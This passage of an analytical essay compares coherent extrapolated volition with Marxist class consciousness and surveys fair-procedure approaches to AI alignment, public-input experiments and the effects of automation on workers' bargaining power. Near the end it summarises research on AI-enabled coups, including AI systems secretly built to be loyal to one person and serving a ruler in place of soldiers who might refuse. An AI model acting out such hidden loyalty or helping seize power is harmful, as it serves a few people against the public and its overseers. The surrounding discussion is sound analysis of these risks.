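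Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the first superintelligence. In one thought experiment, al-Qaeda programmers are building it but are cautious enough to worry about their own errors. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so they would advise him not to trust his present self and to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers should follow this advice too, and that he should as well.

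Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would include small children and uncontacted tribes, even though they can't help or obstruct the project. Yudkowsky says ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead, whom the living can choose to include later. A packer with no shares in the AI company would therefore count as much as its largest investor.

The later account makes an exception to this equality. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would want to own artificial people as slaves. As a safeguard, he suggests extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors separately, weighted by how much each contributed, and giving them a yes-or-no vote on the result. If they reject it, the system would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If they reject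 that result too, the system would shut down.

The contributors apparently include whoever funds the project, so this would give owners a veto that workers lack. In 2004 Yudkowsky listed the possibility that humanity might one day "abandon private property" among several changes that could shock people today. Investors might well want to veto that. But the veto would belong to the investors as they would be after extrapolation, and they could reject only results they found too horrible to allow. Whether the veto protects property therefore depends on how attached to it investors would still be after extrapolation.

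### Real interests

In *Class Consciousness*, the Hungarian Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács (1920) defined class consciousness as the thoughts and feelings people in a given economic position would have if they could fully assess that position and the interests it gives them. It is neither the sum nor the average of what they actually think. He "imputed" it to the class, so most workers could lack it.

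Marxists call the opposite *false consciousness*. One of Lukács's examples comes from Marx, who thought that a worker spends part of the day working unpaid to produce the employer's profit. All her work looks paid because she receives a wage for the whole day. A slave's work all looks unpaid, even the part that provides for his own needs.

Lukács thought that seeing the whole system clearly would be fatal for the owners, because they are a minority and rule in their own interest. For workers, he thought, truth is "a weapon that brings victory". But they also have to overcome a conflict within their own class between immediate interests, such as a wage rise, and the ultimate goal of abolishing classes.

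The British political theorist Steven Lukes describes how workers might come to want the wrong things. In *Power: A Radical View* (second edition, 2005), he distinguishes three dimensions of power. In the warehouse, the owner exercises the first if he wins an open dispute about shifts, and the second if he keeps ownership of the warehouse off the agenda. He exercises the third if he shapes what the packers want, so that no dispute arises. As an example of the third, Lukes cites John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian women who came to see their subjection as natural. Lukes (2012) adds that the powerful need not intend any of this, or even know about it.

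In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss examined two ways to define people's real interests: as what they would want with perfect knowledge, or as what they would want if they had formed their wants in good conditions, free from coercion and severe deprivation. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions, because someone who grew up expecting very little could learn every fact and still have limited ambitions.

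In the 1980s the American philosopher Peter Railton gave a more individual account, based on what a person would want his actual self to want if he knew everything relevant and made no errors of reasoning. A dehydrated traveller craves milk, which would make him feel worse, but his informed self would want him to want clear fluids. The informed self's wishes are for the actual person because the two may have different needs. A packer who knew everything about robots would not need a course in repairing them, but she might want her actual self to take one.

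The comparison between CEV and class consciousness is this report's own, and Yudkowsky mentions neither Marx nor Lukács in his two accounts of CEV. The accounts compared here all start with what people actually want, correct it, and treat the corrected version as a better guide than the original.

| | Whose wants | Correction | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | everyone alive | knowledge, thought, growth as individuals and together | agreement on at least some important matters |
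| Lukács | a class | full grasp of its position in society | opposition between classes until classes end |
| Geuss | a group | perfect knowledge, or good conditions for forming wants | depends on the group and the conditions |
| Railton | one person | full information and no errors of reasoning | advice for that person as she is |

*Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) describes a common criticism of Lukes, that he defines interests by hypothetical desires. CEV relies on hypothetical desires just as heavily. Gilabert avoids them in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique* by defining interests without reference to wants. He thinks some things are good for people even if they do not want them, such as having a say in how they work. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "interest", but someone then has to justify the list of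 goods.

Another difference is that Yudkowsky's correction can change what kind of person someone is, while Lukács insisted on staying within the limits that a class's economic position sets. His fully informed owner is therefore still an owner, with an owner's interests.

### One plan, fully understood

Suppose an owner plans to replace a packer with a robot, and at first both like the idea. The packer expects to become the robot's technician on better pay, and the owner expects more profit. Then they both learn everything there is to know about the plan. It would raise the owner's profit by $20,000 a year, but the packer would lose her job and earn $12,000 less somewhere else. The owner still wants the plan, but the packer now opposes it, so correcting their beliefs has turned an agreement into a conflict.

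Thinking faster might help them find a better version. The plan produces a total gain of $8,000, so both would benefit if he paid her anything between $12,000 and $20,000 a year. But as with splits X and Y, no further fact would settle how to divide the gain.

The conflict would disappear if their values changed. If the packer valued a dollar for the owner at more than 60% of a dollar for herself, she would support the plan without compensation. If each valued the other's money as much as their own, both would support the plan and have no reason to argue about the payment.

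A change in ownership could have the same effect. If she received more than 60% of the extra profit, she would gain from the plan despite losing her job. If the two of them pooled all their income, including her new wages, and split it equally, each would gain $4,000. Both would then want the robot, even if each cared only about their own money.

CEV allows for changes in what people care about, because it asks what they would want if they were more the people they wished they were. An owner who wished he were less greedy might share the gain. Yudkowsky also sees reason to expect some convergence, because the hatreds of opposing groups cancel out while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up. But the owner can want the $20,000 without hating the packer, perhaps because he wants to provide for his children, as she does for hers.

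Lukács leaves a little room for agreement. He says that owners who begin to understand the system must either ignore what they see or suppress their moral instincts, which implies that the truth would disturb those instincts. But he didn't expect a class to give up power because of them. He expected the conflict to end eventually, when the workers abolished classes, including their own. In his view, ownership has to change before everyone's interests can converge, whereas Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of people living under the present arrangements.

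This makes the fourth condition of CEV hard to apply. A system that models people growing up together for another fifty years has to assume something about who owns the warehouses during that time. People who spent those years in a cooperative might want quite different things from people who spent them as owners and employees. Geuss's second definition has the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which conditions are good. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting definitions could lead to different final results, and that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

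If the owner and the packer still disagreed after extrapolation, the result would depend on the fallback rule. A system that left the matter alone, as with the pizza toppings, would let the owner go ahead, since the law already allows him to. A system that flipped a coin, as with the juice, would give the packer an even chance of keeping her job, which most workers would probably prefer.

### Who gets to say what others really want

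In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against dividing people into an actual self and a "real" self that somebody else can speak for. A ruler could then coerce people and claim to be carrying out their own will. Berlin accepted that it may sometimes be right to coerce someone for her own good, but he rejected the claim that she isn't being coerced because her "real" self agrees.

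In a related objection that Lukes quotes, the political scientist Nelson Polsby argued that if an analyst can assign "real" interests to a class and dismiss the class's disagreement as false consciousness, no evidence could prove him wrong. Lukács is open to both objections because he criticised "opportunists" for mistaking what workers actually think for class consciousness, and described the Communist Party as the organised form of that consciousness. A party official who lost a vote among the packers could conclude that they weren't ready to vote, rather than that he had misjudged their interests.

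Lukács has a partial reply. He denied that philosophers bring consciousness to workers from outside, and he saw workers' councils as the workers' own creation. Lukes thinks the idea of real interests is not inherently paternalist. This seems right, because saying that a packer is mistaken does not require claiming any authority to overrule her. Somebody who has shaped her wants for his own benefit has also interfered with her freedom, and it would be odd if she needed protection only from the person who points this out. On the account that Gilabert takes from Geuss, such criticism aims to get people to reflect and free themselves, so it succeeds only when they come to agree.

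Yudkowsky thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, or trust a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests. But he thinks a powerful AI system needs different rules. If someone ignored a genie's warning and insisted on a wish that would kill them, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting them.

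He adds several safeguards. People would not have to treat the system's conclusions as authoritative, and it should preferably set a few general rules instead of managing everyone's lives. It might also need approval from a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only accept or reject it. As people's decisions came closer to their extrapolated wishes, direct voting would take over.

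These safeguards don't fully answer Berlin, because until direct voting takes over, the system could still act against what people say they want. Yudkowsky was also certain that something about a good future would horrify people today, and he doubted that the past should have a veto over it. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* raises the corresponding objection that extrapolated values could be alien to us and that we might not endorse them now. Both traditions are easiest to defend when people can check the correction for themselves. Predictions about what informed people would want can fail, as they did in Hoy and Mager's experiment. A union that thinks the packers have misjudged the robot plan can show them the plan before they vote. If they read it and still want it, the union would have to accept their answer under Yudkowsky's rule for human beings.

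## Fair procedures for people who disagree

If the owner and the packers know all the facts and still disagree, they may at least be able to agree on how to decide. Gabriel recommends looking for this kind of agreement in AI alignment. He sees the main task as finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than finding the true moral theory and building it into machines.

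Gabriel doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth about morality. Each of the main Western theories either has consequences that most people find hard to accept or leaves too many questions unanswered. Even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else. Gabriel takes this point from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building one doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who rejects it, which could amount to domination.

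This argument is about values, and moral agreement would not end the conflict over wages. But people with opposed interests also use fair procedures, as when an employer and a union let an arbitrator settle a pay dispute. Gabriel's procedures might therefore help with conflicts between classes, though it is unclear how much.

### Human rights, ignorance and votes

One of Gabriel's approaches uses Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. A religious packer may want guards on the conveyor belts because she thinks human life is sacred, and an atheist owner may want them because injuries cause suffering. Gabriel thinks human rights are the best candidate for such a consensus worldwide, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them.

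He also thinks that rights not to be harmed have wide support but give an AI system little guidance about what to aim for, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe to individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a machine.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes rights to own property, to join a trade union, to just pay and to reasonable limits on working hours, so the owner and the packers could both appeal to it. A scheduling system that respected the Declaration could not schedule the packers for 90 hours a week, but the Declaration gives no rule for dividing 120 between wages and profit.

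Agreement on a word can also hide conflict over what it requires. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents, the largest share of which were written by companies. The review found that the documents were converging on five principles, one of them justice and fairness. But people who endorse fairness may disagree about whether it applies only to procedures or also to who gains and who loses from AI.

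A second procedure is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*. People imagine choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want safe AI and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they might want humans to be able to control AI, and might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from it and those who lose. A strong principle against such gaps would require AI to do the most for the least well off.

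Suppose the firm that produces 120 has ten workers and one owner. Under split X, each worker gets 5 and the owner 70. Under split Y, each worker gets 7 and the owner 50. Somebody with an equal chance of being any of the eleven expects about 10.9 under either split, so she has no reason to prefer one if she cares only about her expected income. If she wants the worst position to be as good as possible, as Rawls thought people would, she picks Y over X. But she would prefer a third option to both, in which all eleven own the firm equally and get about 10.9 each. Even if shared ownership reduced output, she would prefer it to Y as long as output stayed above 77.

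The veil can therefore be applied to questions of ownership, provided ownership is among the options. Rawls thought that even a capitalist welfare state falls short of justice, and he preferred either widely dispersed property or a democratic form of socialism. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute about whether his principles apply to private companies, since some philosophers think they cover only institutions with legal power to coerce. On that reading, the principles would apply to the tax and property law that an AI company works under, but not directly to the company.

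Gabriel's last approach is to let people choose principles through voting and public discussion. A vote can give a principle legitimacy because people have actually endorsed it, rather than merely having good reason to. But someone has to decide who votes, whether to count individuals or states, and which voting rule to use. The rule can change the winner, as it did with the warehouse schedules. Gabriel doesn't think this makes the approach hopeless, and he follows Sen in expecting imperfect rules that people keep improving.

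### Harvesting trees behind the veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the second route. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept 2,101 for analysis. Each participant had to harvest trees in a group of four, with help from an AI assistant. Some fields had many more trees than others, and a larger harvest was supposed to earn a larger bonus.

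Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant, which could either help the player with the worst field or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the player with the best field. One group knew their own field before choosing, and the other learned it only afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, but Weidinger and colleagues told participants this only in the fourth study.

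| Study | Participants | Setting | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | written description of the harvest | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | same, larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | live computer game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | principles had no verbal description | no significant effect |

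An odds ratio above 1 means that the veil made people more likely to help the worst-off. If half of the informed participants chose to help them, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of participants behind the veil did. The two large studies give the best estimates of the size of the effect, because the first study's interval is very wide.

In the fifth study, participants saw bar charts labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer significant. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need words to reason about morality. But in the other studies, one option referred to the "most disadvantaged", which may have nudged people towards fairness. Either way, whoever words the options has some influence over the choice.

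They also tested whether people would stand by their principle once it hurt them. After the harvest, each participant got a new field and said which principle they would want in another round. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose by it, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated their choice, against 30% of those who had known their field. For people who had chosen the largest total harvest, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%. The extra round was hypothetical, however, so participants gave up nothing by repeating their choice.

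Participants' explanations suggest that fairness mattered more than fear of ending up in a bad field. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political orientation for at most 2.5%. But people explained themselves after choosing, so some may have been describing the option they had picked rather than their reason for picking it.

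Weidinger and colleagues leave for future research what happens if the assistant belongs to one of the players. This is the most important case for class conflict. A warehouse owner already knows whether he is advantaged, and he has more at stake than the players, whose bonus for the harvest was at most £1.50. Even in this low-stakes game, about a third of the people who chose behind the veil to help the worst-off abandoned the principle when it worked to their disadvantage.

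### Drafting common ground

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator and tested it in a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher whose ideal of reasoned agreement Mansbridge criticised. It works with small groups, usually of five, in four steps:

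1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses these predicted votes to select the statements it returns.
3. The people rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system drafts revised statements, and the people vote again.

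Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had been given some training and promised a bonus, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. People's opinions also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by six to nine points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not change.

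The team checked whether minorities lost out by placing each opinion and group statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions also had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the round of criticism, so the minority's objections did affect the text. Opinions still drifted towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

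The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, including by socioeconomic status. Support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77% to 85%, though the evidence for this shift was weak. The evidence was stronger for increases in support for reducing the prison population (from 60% to 75%) and for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country (from 39% to 51%).

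A later essay on the same system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, describes how the system could treat people unfairly. If the model that predicts votes gets them wrong for people who express themselves poorly or write in non-standard English, the result will favour the articulate. The essay proposes showing people their predicted votes so that they can correct them. It also warns that statements for very large groups could become short and bland, and suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, then merging the groups' statements in stages.

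The seating plan would then matter. If 100 of the residents were packers and the organisers spread them evenly, every table would have one packer and nine other people. If the packers sat together, they could write ten statements of their own before anyone merged those with the other tables' statements.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Nobody has to act on the statement the mediator produces. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) went further and trained a model on what the public had said. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which the developer writes a list of principles and an AI system judges answers by that list during training.

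The team, from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and those they considered irrelevant, leaving 275. They considered a statement irrelevant if it called for something this kind of training couldn't achieve, such as having the AI report crimes.

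An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. Each statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off score at about 0.72.

The reported group sizes are 708 and 386, which add up to more than 1,002, so this example is only rough. Suppose 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed that AI companies should share their profits with the workers they replace. About 76% of all participants would then support the statement, but its score would be 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and the team would leave it out. The formula is stricter than majority rule because it lets a sizeable minority block what most people want, although *Alignment as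 Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

According to Anthropic, the public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with the company's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what the chatbot should do, while the company's more often described what it should avoid.

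Huang and colleagues trained one model on each document. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's document showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. On contentious topics, it tended to put the matter in a positive light where the other model refused to answer. But the team had no direct measure of whether the model followed the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how well such models follow individual principles.

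The exercise had a small effect on a real product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this research. Anthropic chose which principle to adopt and had no obligation to adopt any.

### Ten grants and a survey

In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 to each of ten teams to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) studied the teams' reports and interviewed representatives of about half the teams. They praise the variety of the methods. One team at the University of Washington had people judge concrete cases, such as what a chatbot should say about a guest who won't leave, because general principles rarely settle what to do. Another team, Recursive Public, mapped the range of opinion rather than looking only for consensus.

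OpenAI asked the teams for methods that could handle at least 500 people online, and most teams chose similar ones, in which participants vote on short statements and software extracts the ones they agree on. One team said that OpenAI preferred statements about what an AI should or shouldn't do. Moats and Ganguly point out that the teams could have asked people about their problems with AI instead.

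The results were not binding. Marci Harris, who works on technology for public participation, said such exercises are merely "market research" if nothing is at stake. Many of the teams felt that OpenAI was not very interested in the results, and some suspected it already had a plan.

OpenAI has continued to ask for public input. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide. They largely agreed with OpenAI's existing rules, and the company changed some of the rules they disagreed with. The survey achieved more than the grants because it changed a document that OpenAI uses in training. But OpenAI wrote the draft, ran the survey and decided which changes to make. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that such feedback helps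 "keep humanity in control", which is a strong claim for a consultation that the company can ignore.

### Agreements and truces

A developer could build an AI system that works out what the people it affects would agree to, instead of asking the public for principles. Kazeev and Phan describe a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to align AI with standards that all the relevant stakeholders have negotiated. Real negotiations are slow and expensive, so in 2025 Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed *resource-rational contractualism*, in which an AI system approximates the agreement that rational parties would reach, using shortcuts that save effort but lose some accuracy.

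For example, the warehouse scheduler could follow a standing rule when two packers want to swap shifts. When no rule fits, it could estimate what everyone concerned would accept. Before introducing a permanent night shift, it could stop and ask the owner and the union to negotiate.

As with coherent extrapolated volition, the result depends on what happens if there is no agreement. Suppose a new AI system raises output from 100 to 120 if the two classes reach a deal, and they share the gain from the deal equally. If wages would stay at 60 and profit at 40 without a deal, they settle on wages of 70, which is split Y. If the owners could do without half of the workers, so that wages would be 30 and profit 70 without a deal, the same rule gives the workers only 40. A contractualist can reply that only agreements made under the right conditions count. That is reasonable, but the choice of conditions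 then determines most of the result.

Kazeev and Phan object that when people with bad values negotiate, they may endorse those values. If the owner, the managers and most of the packers agreed to bribe a safety inspector, their agreement would not make it right for the scheduler to arrange the payment.

Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) doubt that people will ever converge on one morality, however long and rationally they talk. They want AI developers to treat lasting disagreement as normal and to see alignment as managing conflict. In their view, an AI system should behave appropriately for its setting, let communities adapt it, keep adjusting as norms change, and answer to several centres of authority instead of one.

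There is some evidence that AI can help people live with disagreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in which an AI assistant suggested rewordings to one person in a heated political conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak, but their views on policy stayed the same.

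This may be enough for two religious communities with different chatbots. But like pluralistic alignment, it doesn't settle a schedule that binds everyone in the warehouse, and disagreeing politely about wages doesn't change them. Leibo and colleagues' last principle is more promising for workers because one of the centres of authority could be a union with the power to reject a schedule.

### Talking as unequals

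The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks that seeking consensus is a mistake, because every consensus reflects the current balance of power and excludes somebody. Her alternative, called *agonism*, is that democracy should give conflict an outlet in which opponents fight as *adversaries*, who accept each other's right to exist, and not as enemies. Applied to class, the argument is that consensus favours people who are content with the present order. Yudkowsky's rules would favour them too, by making changes easier to block than to bring about.

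In Collective Constitutional AI, a group that disliked a proposal could keep it out of the document. Requiring broad agreement in this way favors whatever already exists, which isn't always what owners want. If the law already gave packers a week's notice of their shifts, the requirement would protect that right against an owner who wanted to abolish it. With AI, this bias hurts workers mainly because companies already own the systems.

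In Tessler and colleagues' assembly, opinion moved towards higher minimum wages and fewer prisoners, although opposition to free childcare from birth may have grown. This also counts against the idea that searching for common ground always makes people more conservative. A Marxist could answer that a higher minimum wage is compatible with capitalism, and that nobody asked the assembly who should own the companies.

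The American philosopher Iris Marion Young pointed out that calm, formal argument is a style that educated people learn, so discussion among unequals tends to favour the educated even when everyone gets a turn. In a 2001 essay, she imagined an activist who refuses to join official discussions because existing inequalities have already shaped who attends and which options are considered. Young thought that protest from outside was necessary as well as discussion.

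The AI mediator removes some of these inequalities. People write in private, so a packer doesn't have to contradict her manager to his face, and the system gives every predicted vote the same weight. The rise from 0.29 to 0.36 is good evidence that minority opinions stayed in the text, but it doesn't show that poorer people did equally well, because the minority on a given question may be rich or poor. Independent raters saw no difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in how fairly they summarised opinions or whether they included the minority view.

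None of this helps if the sponsor has chosen the question. Weidinger and colleagues offered players two principles, neither of which let them share the fields. Tessler and colleagues vetted their questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, which is sensible in an experiment but might rule out some real disputes. When Moats and Ganguly held a small discussion with teachers in Kolkata, they expected complaints about ChatGPT's Western examples. The teachers didn't mind these, but one worried that if schools across the country used ChatGPT to write quizzes, students would learn to predict the questions. In an open discussion, participants can raise problems the organisers hadn't thought of, but only if the organisers let them.

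### Which procedures could reach ownership

Moats and Ganguly argue that a democratic process for a technology is incomplete unless it considers the economic model and who owns the data and infrastructure. They found that only one of the ten teams OpenAI funded tried to give a particular affected community some ownership of a model's output. That team, Ubuntu, worked with African artists on an image generator that could trace each picture back to the artists whose work it drew on, so that those artists could get credit and payment.

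A public constitution can change what a chatbot tells a warehouse packer about injury compensation, but it cannot give her shares in the company. Human rights can set minimum conditions at work. The veil of ignorance can justify a particular distribution of income or property but cannot bring it about. Tessler and colleagues suggest using their mediator in contract negotiations, where it might help a union and an owner find a deal that both prefer to a strike, though the terms would still reflect how easily each side could walk away.

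Binding procedures, such as legislation and collective agreements, can address distribution and ownership. Two of OpenAI's ten teams thought it important that public participation could serve government regulation instead of companies' self-regulation. Public deliberation has changed an important algorithm before. In the early 2000s, critics of the American system for allocating donated kidneys questioned whether it treated older patients and different demographic groups fairly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that a twenty-year process of repeated consultations with patients, doctors and other affected people led to a new algorithm that weighs ten factors.

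Kidney patients did not have to persuade a private owner to give up part of his profit, but workers replaced by AI would. An AI company can hold a fair discussion about sharing its revenue with them and then decline to do it. The result binds the company only if the law requires it to comply or the workers can make refusal expensive.

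## Workers' bargaining power and the ownership of AI

Workers' bargaining power depends on how much their employer loses when they walk out. A warehouse owner who needs packers has to pay them enough to keep them, even if his AI systems serve only him. Once machines can do the packing, he no longer has that reason to pay them. The packers' livelihood then depends far more on who owns the machines and whose goals the machines pursue.

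### Splitting 100

John Nash published a mathematical model of bargaining in 1950. Suppose a firm and its workers can earn 100 a year together. Without a deal, the workers could earn 20 elsewhere, and the firm would earn whatever it could without them. These amounts are their *fallbacks*. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If both sides care only about money and are equally skilled at bargaining, they split equally what the deal adds to their combined fallbacks.

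| What the firm can earn without the workers | What a deal adds | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

In the second row, nobody has lost a job. The workers produce as much as before, but their wages have halved because the firm could now manage without them.

The assumption of equal negotiating skill matters less as the firm's fallback rises. If the owner negotiated better and the workers got only a quarter of what the deal adds, they would earn 40, 25 and 20 in the three rows. In the third row the deal adds nothing, so the workers cannot get more than 20 however well their union negotiates.

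With equal bargaining skill, wages equal (workers' fallback + joint output − firm's fallback) / 2. AI usually changes more than one of these amounts. If it raised joint output from 100 to 160 and let the firm earn 60 alone, wages would stay at 60, and any joint output above 160 would raise them. But if other employers automate at the same time, the workers will find it harder to earn 20 elsewhere. If their fallback fell to 10, their wages in the second row would be 25 instead of 30.

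### Marx on machines and strikes

Marx described both effects in *Capital Volume One* (1867). He wrote that a machine "immediately becomes a competitor of the workman himself", and he considered machinery the most powerful weapon capital had against strikes. He cited James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who introduced self-acting machine tools because of the engineers' strikes of 1851. Nasmyth told an official commission that he had cut the number of adult men he employed from 1,500 to 750 and that his profits had risen considerably.

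Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, concludes that employers automate where labour resists most and costs most. If so, unions that win higher wages also give employers more reason to automate. In the example, a machine that lets the firm earn 60 without the workers raises profit from 40 to 70, so the owner would pay up to 30 a year for it, even if he never used it. If the workers had settled for wages of 40, the machine would be worth only 10 a year to him.

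Marx thought that dismissing workers also weakens the bargaining position of those who keep their jobs. In *Capital* he calls the unemployed and half-employed an "industrial reserve army", whose competition forces people in work to accept longer hours and lower pay. Unions and laws affect wages too, so he goes too far in claiming that the size of this army alone governs the general movement of wages. But the competition he describes is still a reason for a packer to care about automation in other warehouses.

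Economists of Marx's time, including John Stuart Mill, held that machinery frees enough capital to employ everyone it puts out of work. Marx answered with the example of a carpet manufacturer who pays 100 workers £30 a year each. The manufacturer dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 he saves on machinery, which leaves none of it to hire anyone. If the machinery had cost £1,000, the other £500 would have paid about 16 of the 50. The example leaves out the customers, who may spend less on carpets if the price falls and more on other things. Marx conceded that machinery can increase employment in other industries, but he expected most of the dismissed workers to be too specialised to benefit.

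A technology's early effects on workers can be misleading, as they were for the English hand-loom weavers. Mechanical spinning made yarn so cheap and plentiful that weavers at first had full-time work and higher earnings. More people took up the trade until, by Marx's count, there were 800,000 weavers, and then the power loom ruined them. A translator or programmer whose income rises because AI does the first draft could be in the same position as a weaver before the power loom.

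Marx's statistics are less conclusive than his history. Between 1861 and 1868 the British cotton industry added 1.6 million spindles and lost 50,505 jobs, about 11% of the total. But the American Civil War cut off much of its raw cotton in those years, so it is hard to say how many of those jobs were lost to machinery. Wages also eventually recovered. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%, but that wages grew faster than output per worker over the following sixty years.

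Marx also noticed that some of the new jobs were in domestic service, as owners with growing incomes hired people to wait on them. The 1861 census for England and Wales counted 1,208,648 servants, slightly more than all the textile factories and mines together employed. Such work may well survive in an automated economy, but servants have much less power than factory workers when they strike.

### When a government needs its people less

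Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from firms to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, unions lose leverage, and votes and consumer choices may count for less, even if no AI seizes power. They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people lose influence relative to AI but may still live well, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need.

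Drago and Laine's *Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares this future with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty. A government funded by oil gains little from keeping its people healthy and educated, because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Drago and Laine expect the same of governments funded by taxes on AI companies. They think the effect would be stronger with AI, because oil states still need people to run the army and the civil service.

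Drago and Laine's own examples show how much depends on politics. They compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014 and had each been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers share the money when they believe their survival depends on it.

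Norway did better than either. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine list Norway among states that get most of their earnings from resources, but by their own figure oil brings in only about 30% of government revenue. The Norwegian government still depends on taxing workers, so its success is weak evidence about a government that doesn't need their taxes.

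Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more abrupt loss of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Anthropic in its constitution for Claude, they worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part in a coup. A leader could rely on AI systems loyal to him alone, someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that others use, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. People would lose leverage over a ruler who could govern without them, for the same reason that workers lose bargaining power when a firm can produce without them.

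The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel look further ahead in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). In the past, more machines usually made workers more valuable, because someone had to operate them, so wages grew along with capital. If AI and robots replace workers completely, this limit on inequality disappears, and almost all income goes to whoever owns capital. Suppose one family has 100 times the wealth of another, and both earn 10% a year. If the richer family spends 2% of its wealth each year and the other spends 6%, the richer family will have about 213 times as much after twenty years. Trammell and Patel favour internationally coordinated taxes on capital, since capital can move abroad.

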